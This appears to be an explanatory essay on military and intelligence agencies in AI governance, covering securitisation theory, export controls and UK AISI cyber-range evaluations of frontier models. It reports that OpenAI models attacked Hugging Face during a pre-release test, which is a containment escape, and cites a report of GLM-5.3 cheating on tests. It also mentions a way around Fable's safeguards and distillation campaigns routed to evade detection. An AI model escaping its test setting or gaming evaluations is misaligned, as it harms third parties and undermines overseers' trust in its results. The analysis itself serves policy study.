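# Military and intelligence institutions in the governance of powerful AI

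## The institutions involved and the roles they can play

Military and intelligence institutions help govern artificial intelligence (AI) when they help decide who may build the most capable systems, who may use them and how closely to guard them. Their involvement has grown quickly. Most of the public record comes from the United States, where the National Security Agency now decides which AI models have hacking abilities strong enough to call for early government access. The armed forces buy AI from some of the same companies that develop these models, and the Director of National Intelligence has chaired a federal task force on AI since October 2026. In Britain, a civilian institute leads testing. In China, the ruling party has authority over both the regulators and the army.

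Defence ministries and armed forces have the largest budgets of the institutions concerned. The US Defense Department is a dominant buyer of military technology, funds research through its agency DARPA and writes the American rules on autonomous weapons. President Trump has renamed it the Department of War by executive order, though formally changing the name requires an act of Congress. Signals-intelligence agencies, such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ, intercept foreign communications. They usually also protect their own government's secret networks, since making and breaking codes require similar skills. Foreign-intelligence agencies, such as the CIA and Britain's MI6, recruit human sources abroad and report on what other states can do and intend to do.

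Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia design and maintain American nuclear weapons for the Department of Energy. Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, suggests in its June 2026 guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* that secret tests of AI models might move to these laboratories because they have classified buildings and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The department's supercomputing laboratories were also the first to run frontier models in classified settings.

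Civilian agencies work alongside these institutions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian government networks, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, also in Commerce, administers export controls. Civilian testers can normally publish their findings, which intelligence agencies seldom do. That difference may be narrowing. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

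Several American institutions changed their names in late 2026, after Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had become the Super Intelligence Office. The NSA's AI Security Center is now called the *Super Intelligence Security Center* on its web page. An October NSA press release lists a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence at NIST, apparently the new name for CAISI. The new names don't reflect a change in the technology, and researchers generally still reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass human intelligence.

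### Models, weights and their makers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The same model can write software, translate an intercepted message and draft a supply plan. Developers produce these abilities by training a neural network, essentially a very large mathematical function, on vast amounts of text and other data, rather than by programming explicit rules. Training gradually adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, to improve its outputs. A model can have trillions of weights, according to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Engineers cannot tell what a model will do by inspecting its weights, so they have to test it.

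Weights are also a file that fits on ordinary storage drives, although training may tie up a data centre for months. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore keep the weights of their leading models to themselves and sell access to the models. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. A government that wants to use or restrict a closed model can bargain with the company that holds it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once copies are circulating. The White House told developers in August 2026 that the American programme for early testing would leave out open-weight models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

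States built the first nuclear weapons and many of the first codebreaking machines themselves because no private market for them existed. By contrast, the basic design of language models comes from a 2017 paper by Google researchers, and the companies that scaled it up could raise money for chips, electricity and very high salaries on the prospect of selling the models to hundreds of millions of people. A public agency with annual budgets and fixed pay grades struggles to compete for the same chips and engineers.

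Officials may get a new model later than the public does. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, but federal customers could not get them through its government-approved service until August. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump's June directive on AI in military and intelligence work, ordered agencies to speed up their purchasing to close this gap.

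### Five roles

State institutions can play five roles in relation to these models. A customer acquires AI for its own work. A tester measures what a model can do, especially what harm it could help someone do. A protector helps developers secure their models and methods against theft and sabotage. A collector gathers intelligence on other countries' AI. A sponsor pays for development and influences its direction. If the state also holds the weights and has the final say over their use, it is an owner.

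The Pentagon buys the Maven Smart System from Palantir, the software company that built it. Military staff use the platform to combine intelligence from many sources, follow events on a battlefield and direct forces. Vincent reported that spending on it has surged in 2026, largely because the department's leaders ordered it converted into a formal programme of record, which gives a project a settled place in the defence budget. A customer influences a supplier mainly through its contract. It can demand terms or go elsewhere, but the threat to leave is weak if no rival product is as good.

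Testers examine what a product could do in anybody's hands, while a careful buyer checks only whether it suits the buyer's own purposes. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers may give the government access to a model with strong cyber abilities for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary and the order creates no licensing power, so an alarming result does not by itself give the government a right to stop the release.

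Agencies can protect AI companies by sharing intelligence on threats, staging mock attacks on their systems, helping to vet staff or advising on how to guard data centres, all of which appear in NSPM-11. A public example is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this to American models through millions of requests, many routed through intermediaries to avoid detection, and recommended countermeasures to developers.

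The same advisory depends on intelligence collection. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, which a developer could hardly establish from its own server logs. In NSPM-11, the White House made such work a priority for the Director of National Intelligence, who is to ensure the collection and analysis of intelligence on foreign AI, from chips and data centres to applications and government policy. Foreign models can also be studied through testing. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, measured what the product can do and needed no secret source inside the company.

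In-Q-Tel, the venture firm that the CIA backs to invest in technology useful to spies, is an old example of sponsorship. While Tulsi Gabbard was Director of National Intelligence, she sought to move In-Q-Tel under her office, and the CIA and others objected that the move could damage the firm's independence, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption*. Full ownership of a frontier model would be a much larger step, and no US agency has publicly claimed to have taken it. However, NSPM-11 allows agencies to develop AI internally where commercial products do not meet security or mission requirements.

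These roles conflict. A customer wants fast delivery and few restrictions on use, while a tester must be willing to report that the product is dangerous. A protector needs the developer's trust because it sees the company's weaknesses, but a collector's job is to learn what others want to hide. A company that opens its systems to the state in one of these roles has reason to ask who else in the government will learn what they contain. Executive Order 14409 partly addresses this concern by making early access subject to rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and the government's own insider risks.

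### Several roles in one agency

These roles can overlap considerably, as they do at the NSA. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, also commands US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, and serves as National Manager for the security of classified and military systems. Before his confirmation, he promised in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) to balance these distinct posts. One person therefore leads both offensive and defensive work, and AI is relevant to both.

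The NSA is a customer for powerful AI, and its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has said, "We want access to all the models." Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the agency was already using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model, in April 2026. The Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs, had by then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on military use. By May the agency and Anthropic were completing a classified contract with a provision to keep the model away from Americans' data, US officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The New York Times later reported, according to Defense One's summary, that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

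The NSA has a testing role because its director decides which models cross the cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409. It also has a protective role through its security centre, and it was founded to collect intelligence. The practical case for combining these roles is the agency's expertise. Horizon counts the NSA's technical cyber staff among the strongest in government, and people who attack networks professionally should be able to recognise a dangerous model. OpenAI and others have nonetheless argued that evaluation belongs in a civilian agency.

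Two episodes from 2026 show how these roles can conflict. In June, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic on national-security grounds, the company pulled back its newest models, and parts of the NSA lost a tool they were using, as Defense One (2026) reported. The government later lifted the restrictions. In December, after AI developers disclosed new findings that bear on encryption, the NSA told agencies with national security systems to upgrade their cryptography and isolate whatever they could not fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The NSA was acting as a defender, but it can also use weaknesses in encryption to read foreign communications. Developers who report such weaknesses to the government are therefore informing both the NSA's defensive side and its intelligence-gathering side.

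### From Project Maven to the directives of 2026

State involvement on this scale is recent. In April 2017 the Pentagon set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, known as Project Maven, to have software pick out objects in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google supplied some of the technology, but after thousands of its employees protested in 2018 it announced that it would not renew the contract. Maven continued with other suppliers, and the Palantir platform now bears its name. The NSA took on a protective role in September 2023, when it announced its AI Security Center. The NSA's director at the time, Paul Nakasone, spoke of stopping foreign actors from stealing American AI (Breaking Defense, 2023). President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 divided duties in testing, protection and use among the defence and intelligence agencies, but made CAISI's civilian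 forerunner the developers' main point of contact for voluntary testing. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws, and cyber agencies became central to policy. Executive Order 14409 followed on 2 June and gave NIST only a consultative role. Three days later NSPM-11 replaced Biden's memorandum and ordered faster adoption.

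### Who leads in the United States, the United Kingdom and China

| | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall direction | White House, with a task force under the Director of National Intelligence | Civilian science and technology ministry | Communist Party leadership |
| Testing or review of models | NSA for the cyber threshold; CAISI under voluntary agreements | UK AI Security Institute | Cyberspace Administration of China, for services offered to the public |
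| Signals intelligence | NSA | GCHQ | Chiefly the armed forces |
| Main military user | Defense Department | Ministry of Defence | People's Liberation Army |

The American task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has members from both the security and civilian sides of government. Besides its chairman, Jay Clayton, they include the Pentagon's research chief and the heads of the consumer-protection and federal personnel agencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

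The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of a civilian ministry, tests frontier models, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, advises on protection. Intelligence services can also get access to models through the institute. Axios reported that British counterparts of the NSA said they had gained access to Mythos this way. Under the American order of June 2026, the intelligence agency makes the decision and the civilian standards body advises. But an institution's formal position does not determine its influence in practice, and a small civilian institute may rely heavily on secret expertise.

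China also relies on companies to build its leading models, but the state has more control over them. The Cyberspace Administration, a regulator that answers to the party, requires security assessments and registration for generative AI services that could sway public opinion, and much of this scrutiny concerns political content. The Ministry of State Security handles foreign intelligence and counter-espionage. The People's Liberation Army, which answers to the party's Central Military Commission, has been looking to integrate language models across its command and intelligence systems, according to CNAS. Outsiders know much less about which Chinese body, if any, tests new models' hacking abilities before release, or what that body could do about an alarming result.

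## What it means to treat AI as a security matter

AI is already a security matter in a bureaucratic sense when an intelligence agency decides which AI models need early government testing. Scholars of international relations often have a stricter sense in mind, securitisation, in which someone presents an issue as an existential threat so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. The idea comes from the Copenhagen School, whose main statement is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde.

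### Speaker, threat and audience

In the 1998 account, securitisation begins when a speaker, usually one with some authority, claims that the survival of something worth protecting is in danger. This thing, called the referent object, is often the state, but it can also be an economy, a culture or a species. The speaker then asks for an exceptional measure, one that would normally break the rules, such as detention without trial. Until an audience agrees, the speaker has made only a securitising move. Buzan and his co-authors wrote that "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such", a line that Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka quote in their review article *‘Securitization’ revisited*.

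The Copenhagen School compares calling an issue a security problem to placing a bet, making a promise or naming a ship, because in each case saying the words is itself an act, according to E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*. The label can change what a government is able to do about the issue, whether or not the danger is real. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that the school's members feared security language would put the state at the centre and lead to escalating responses outside legal and political limits.

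The audience is the least developed part of the theory. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public but won Parliament's agreement, so whether "the audience" accepted his case depends on which audience is meant. Balzacq and his co-authors recommend looking for the enabling audience, whose agreement gives the speaker the power to act. For AI in the United States, the enabling audience may sometimes be a handful of companies, because the government needs their cooperation to examine a closed model.

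### Security as routine

Didier Bigo, Jef Huysmans and others put less weight on speeches. In an essay on immigration, Bigo questioned the assumption that better information would stop people from treating migrants as a security problem. He studied police officers, border guards and intelligence officers, whose daily work joins migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking into a single continuum of dangers. These professionals claim to understand the dangers better than outsiders, and their databases and procedures remain in use long after a speech is forgotten. Tugba Basaran, another scholar in this tradition, found that ordinary laws can create exceptional places, such as waiting zones inside airports, which anyone looking only for emergency decrees would miss.

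For AI, this approach focuses on security clearances, classified tests and the lists of software flaws that agencies share. Such routines could make AI a security matter even if no politician called it an existential threat. However, the approach is less precise than the Copenhagen definition, which allows for the possibility that the NSA could handle AI without securitising it. If every routine of a security agency counts, it is hard to say how that could happen.

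### Related ideas

Militarisation means armed forces taking over a task or military aims shaping a technology. The Pentagon can buy targeting software through an ordinary contract without persuading anyone that the nation's survival is at stake. A government can also securitise an issue without involving soldiers, and Rita Floyd, a theorist of the ethics of security, cites national responses to Covid-19 as examples in E-International Relations' *Interview*.

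Nationalisation means that the state takes ownership or control of a company or its models, possibly for purely economic reasons. Ordinary safety regulation sets standing rules for everyone who sells a certain kind of product. The European Union's AI Act largely works this way, since developers of high-risk systems must pass set checks before selling them.

"Riskification" is the hardest idea to separate from securitisation. *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012), a study of climate politics, treated risk as distinct from security. Some writers had argued that risk was a wider form of security, one that made exceptional measures permanent and extended them to hypothetical dangers. As Gaan restates the distinction, a threat is a direct cause of harm, while a risk is a condition that makes harm possible and calls for long-term precaution. A criminal group that uses an AI model to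 break into hospitals is a threat. Releasing capable models while much software is badly secured creates a risk, because it makes many such attacks possible. Testing models and repairing software are precautions against that risk.

### Four cases

The table applies the Copenhagen School's five conditions to four examples from the AI debate. None of them meets every condition.

| Case | Speaker | Thing said to be in danger | Claim of a threat to survival | Audience acceptance | Exceptional measure |
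|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing with an NSA threshold | White House | Government networks and critical infrastructure | No | Companies may decline | No |
| Export ban on one company's models | Commerce Department | National security in general | Not in public | Not sought | Yes |
| Call to win an AI race | White House | American dominance | Only by implication | Partly, from industry | No |
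| Researcher's warning of extinction | A scientist | Humanity | Yes | Limited | No |

The testing scheme under Executive Order 14409 is closer to riskification. The law firm McDermott explains in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* that the Treasury, the NSA and CISA must build a classified benchmark for cyber abilities, but companies' participation in the scheme is voluntary. On Bigo's view, the scheme is a much better example of securitisation, because intelligence professionals define the danger with a test that outsiders cannot inspect. McDermott also warns that the framework could become a standard of care, the level of caution that courts expect of a reasonable company. It could then constrain developers without any politician asking for exceptional powers.

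The export ban of June 2026 was exceptional. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called unprecedented. But the order came in a letter to one company, and accounts differ on how much officials explained. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that the government pointed to a way around Fable's safeguards that a trusted partner had found. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, wrote that the department never explained the controls.

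In either case, a flaw in one model's safeguards falls far short of a threat to the nation's survival. Anthropic obeyed the legal order, but this does not show that it accepted the argument for it. The company said that any power to block unsafe models should rest on a transparent process set out in statute, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Under a strict reading of the 1998 definition, one of the most drastic American measures against an AI model was not securitisation. This seems to be a weakness in the definition, and it supports Basaran's point that governments can produce exceptional results through existing legal tools.

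Calls to win an AI race appear in official documents as well as speeches. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" (Klare 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). In October 2026 Trump said the new Super Intelligence Force would ensure that America "continues to lead the World", according to Eastern Eye. A country can lose its lead and survive, so a call to win the race is a claim about national survival only if the speaker adds that a rival would use its lead to conquer or coerce.

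*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows that industry has adopted the security framing. When the administration invited comments on the plan, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all appealed to national security. The paper argues that such language turns choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival, which makes regulation very hard to defend. But the companies had a commercial interest in fewer rules, so their appeals are weak evidence that the security argument persuaded them. The plan also fits the Copenhagen School's theory awkwardly, because the theory was mainly concerned with states escaping their normal constraints, whereas the administration promised to free private firms from theirs through ordinary policy.

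A researcher who warns that AI could kill everyone is making a fully existential claim. Scholars call security claims on this scale macrosecuritisation, and *Chinese Macrosecuritization* applies the concept to China's part in global debates about nuclear weapons and climate. The researcher usually lacks the authority to turn the claim into policy. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, had far more standing when he urged world leaders to manage the "existential threat" of runaway AI development. Even so, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) found that existing regulation addressed issues such as privacy, consumer safety and discrimination piecemeal.

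A researcher who calls for emergency powers is making a securitising move, but calling for a licensing law to be passed after open debate is normal politics, however frightening the warning. Bigo is suspicious of the warnings themselves, arguing that talk of AI replacing the human species draws attention away from structural change and helps existing practices of power continue.

### How governments describe the danger

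The audience plays a different role in a one-party state, where leaders do not need to win a contested vote before they act. *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) examines official Chinese discourse and argues that the central government was securitising AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. On this account, the leadership wanted these groups' effort more than their permission. Old anxieties about technological weakness and the security of the regime made the security argument persuasive at home. Zeng warned that securitisation could also make policy more inward-looking and nationalistic, and so damage the AI industry that Beijing wanted to build.

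According to Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, ChatGPT's success intensified fears in China of falling behind in strategic competition and of losing control over ideology. The government responded with rules on generative AI that were meant partly to preserve domestic stability.

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compared policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. It measured which words appeared within 15 words of "safety" more often than chance would predict. In the European texts, the strongest association was with "health". In the American texts it was with "robustness", followed by "reliability". The Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was most strongly associated with "stability". Governments that sign a joint statement on AI safety may therefore have different dangers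 in mind: a harmful product, an unreliable system or social unrest.

The study's picture of an American approach centred on sectors such as education, employment and finance is probably out of date. Its American texts include President Biden's 2023 order on AI, but Trump revoked the previous administration's AI policies in January 2025, and the study predates the security directives of June 2026. More fundamentally, word patterns cannot show whether an audience accepted a claim or whether an exceptional measure followed, so the study is better evidence of what officials mean by safety than of securitisation in the 1998 sense.

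Another explanation, from *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), is that people can check alarming stories about familiar AI products against their own experience, whereas claims about abstract and distant systems meet less resistance. The events of 2026 fit this argument only partly. American officials acted after Mythos had shown that it could find flaws in existing software, so they were responding to more than a forecast. But few members of the public had used the model, so most could not judge the danger for themselves.

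### When securitisation is justified

Most scholars in this field think securitisation should be avoided. Floyd thinks it is sometimes right, for example against a highly lethal infectious disease, and has adapted just-war theory to set out when. *Symposium introduction* summarises her conditions. There must be a real existential threat, meaning a sufficiently probable danger to the survival or essential character of something, which may be a political order, an ecosystem or individual people. Whatever is threatened must be morally worth defending, and those who securitise must sincerely intend to protect it. A state is worth defending if it meets its people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders. The expected good must outweigh the expected harm, and securitisation must have a reasonable prospect of success, better than that of less harmful alternatives. Securitisation that meets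 these conditions is permissible, but it becomes a duty only when ordinary politics has failed to deal with the threat.

Human extinction would count as an existential harm, but researchers disagree widely about its probability. Cyber attacks are easier to document, but most cause only the loss of money or data, which would not count as existential harm. However, Floyd counts threats to individuals as well as states, so an AI-assisted attack that shut down hospitals and killed patients might qualify even if the state was never in danger.

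The export ban shows how hard it can be to judge whether a government is trying to protect people from harm or to protect its lead in AI. A defender of the ban can point out that it followed a specific report about Fable's safeguards, and that the department eased it after Anthropic worked with officials on the risks. A critic can cite CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, which quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the work with the company would "strengthen America's leadership in AI".

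Whether a restriction is proportionate and likely to succeed depends largely on what the delay achieves. Supporters can argue that even a few weeks let defenders repair software before attackers gain the same tools. But Anthropic had to shut out all its customers because it could not reliably check their nationality, and it said that other public models had similar weaknesses. Klare reports that experts expected other companies, some of them Chinese, to have comparable abilities soon if they did not already. If so, restricting one model gains little time. A ban would also have to promise better results than voluntary testing, which is available and less harmful. The argument for exceptional measures would be stronger if only one developer had a lethal capability and no rival was close.

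Floyd also requires securitisation to end once the threat has passed, ideally with a public declaration. The export ban lasted 18 days, but the classified benchmark has no comparable end point because the agencies must maintain it as well as create it. If the benchmark counts only as precaution, Floyd's rules on ending securitisation do not apply to it, even though it may shape AI policy for much longer than the ban did.

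Ian Loader, a criminologist who responded to Floyd in the same symposium, doubts that officials would use her conditions. Officials often deny that they are securitising anything, and they make such decisions in moments of urgency and anxiety. Floyd accepts that no real case may ever have met the standard. With AI, the best evidence of a model's cyber abilities may be classified, which would prevent outsiders from checking whether the threat is real. Under Floyd's theory, securitisation cannot be justified without a real threat, even if the other conditions are met.

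## When a new capability outgrows existing protections

Most calls for tighter security around an AI model begin with something the model has newly become able to do. They need no claim about national survival, because they rest on a more ordinary argument with four premises:

1. The capability lets its user do grave harm or gain a large advantage.
2. People who did not build the model could obtain the capability.
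3. Existing protections date from a time when less was at stake.
4. Stronger protection delays others for long enough to be useful.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. If they are, the developer has good reason to guard the model more closely, and the state has some reason to help or to insist that it do so.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It could hack old and widely used software, so Anthropic offered it only to selected companies and the US government, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Such previews were meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers had similar tools, according to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The study also repeats a report, which outsiders cannot check, that Mythos could breach the government's most sensitive classified systems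 within hours.

The best public evidence comes from UK AISI. It first used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded at them 73% of the time.

A real attack requires many such steps in sequence, so UK AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from looking around to taking full control. This would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, averaged 16. In May a newer version of Mythos finished in 6 of 10 attempts,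 according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the April version had failed to complete.

Governments reacted quickly. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (2026) that officials in Washington had stopped treating government testing as an obstacle to rapid progress. Executive Order 14409 followed in June, with its NSA-run threshold and a clearinghouse through which government and industry could find and repair software flaws together. Later that month, leaders from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). The US government eventually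 let Anthropic give a successor, Mythos 5, to about 100 businesses and federal agencies (Tech.co, *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model*).

### Test results and real harm

The Last Ones was arguably an easy target. Nobody was defending the network, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the model started with access that a real attacker would have to gain. UK AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, said in June that much of the AI-written malware that researchers had found in real use wasn't very good.

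Later tests answer part of this objection. In December UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network with automated protection on its machines and no planted route for an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the research systems in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed attempts. The median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no security team to respond. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the researchers intended.

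Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed a hard test called Zero Energy every time. Yet OpenAI had disclosed in July that this model and a stronger unreleased one were behind a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two models were working on a hacking challenge in a pre-release test, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). A model that fails a hard test can therefore still help break into a real company. The evidence of serious harm from cyber attacks is now strong, but harm on the scale of many deaths is still a forecast.

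### How others could obtain the capability

An outsider could steal a model's weights, use prompts to bypass a closed model's safeguards, distil a new model from its outputs or build a comparable one independently. The White House played down distillation in a memorandum of 23 April 2026, arguing that distilled models match the original only on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer consistently true. He cited the cyber ability of GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

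Independent development is harder to prevent than copying. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos. UK AISI published the GPT-5.5 result only weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

This evidence supports the claim that others could obtain the capability, but it weakens the case for guarding any one model. If rivals can soon build an equally capable model, there is little to gain from stealing the weights or from protecting them. Strict protection makes most sense when copying a model would be much faster than building an equivalent, which is plausible for some months after a breakthrough, while rivals are still training their own.

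### Protections set for smaller stakes

After the Zero Energy results, Haigh advised organisations to remove unnecessary internet connections, fix flaws promptly, protect administrators' accounts and keep tested backups. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that he acknowledged none of this advice was new. A critic can fairly conclude that the old protections were sound and that organisations failed to apply them. If so, the answer is better maintenance rather than a new security regime around AI developers.

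The reply is that organisations now need to act faster. Haigh wanted them to repair flaws within hours rather than days and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Public bodies were also short-staffed. By May 2026, CISA had lost about a third of its staff, roughly 1,000 employees, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. It then planned to hire just over 300.

Developers' own precautions had also fallen behind. The Hugging Face attack came out of a test, which means OpenAI's containment was too weak for the models it was testing. The critic is largely right about hospitals and water companies, which mostly need help with familiar work. AI developers have a newer problem, because they must contain their models as well as protect them from theft.

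### The arithmetic of delay

Restricting a model delays misuse only until someone has an equally capable model without the restrictions. For criminals this will usually be an open-weight model, since they can run it privately and remove its safeguards. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates this delay from tests of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it places 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On single tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) made the same comparison. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

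*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later analysis by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, compared Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, with the most capable closed models. In December, Haigh had put the gap at 4 to 6 months. Adding each gap to a closed model's release month gives the period when an open-weight model would be expected to match it.

| Estimated gap | Open equal of Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Open equal of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
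|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 months (Haigh) | August to October 2026 | January to March 2027 |
| 4 to 7 months (AISI, July 2026) | August to November 2026 | January to April 2027 |
| 6 to 7 months (Barry) | October to November 2026 | March to April 2027 |
| 6 to 10 months (AISI, most of 2025) | October 2026 to February 2027 | March to July 2027 |

UK AISI warned that the gap it had measured did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos's sudden jump, and this caution seems to have been justified. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came closest to repeating it in July. It finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and averaged 17 steps, against 22 for the first Mythos, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best closed models were able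 to run code of their choice in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 was unable to do so in any.

Z.ai then announced GLM-5.3 in August. In tests by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, it completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). But on Barry's index, GLM-5.3 was at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier, in January or February, before Mythos existed.

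Some reports made stronger claims for open models. In July, Sivesind (2026) wrote in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding software flaws. In November, the security firm A Security found that GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash equalled or beat five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI (Infosecurity Magazine, *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*). However, A Security's test used web applications with planted weaknesses and included no Anthropic models. Finding flaws is also only part of an attack, and none of these results shows that an open model equals Mythos at a whole attack. By early December, nearly eight months after the announcement, the delay had apparently lasted longer than the 4 to 7 months that UK AISI's figures implied.

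The delay was much shorter for closed models. By August, four publicly released ones had finished The Last Ones. Their developers can watch for misuse and ban customers, which nobody can do with an open model, but some attackers will get past those controls. Anthropic's decision therefore kept equivalent models with such controls off the market for weeks or a few months at most, while equivalents without them took far longer to arrive. Open releases also do not reveal what a government has in private. CSIS found that most assessments expected China to have such capabilities within slightly less than a year, if it did not have them already.

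Since the nearest rival limits how long a developer can usefully hold back a model, developers could gain more time by acting together. Frazier and Rozenshtein propose that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence, to arrange voluntary agreements not to deploy models with certain capabilities. The law gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. But such agreements would cover American companies, and the open models in question are Chinese. Z.ai did hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, but only for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

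The value of a delay depends on how defenders use it. A software company that repairs flaws in days can do a great deal in eight months, while a town water utility with old control systems may do almost nothing. CSIS reported that the best results from AI-assisted defence still came from pilot projects, and Axios found that infighting in Washington had slowed preparations. The Mythos case therefore supports the claim that protection can give defenders time, but there is much less evidence that they used it well.

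### Biology and AI research

An engineered pandemic could kill far more people than a cyber attack, but there is less evidence that AI makes such a pandemic more likely. Frontier models score far higher on UK AISI's biology questions than people with doctorates, who answered 38% correctly. AISI adds that knowledge alone does not make a model as useful in the laboratory as a trained researcher.

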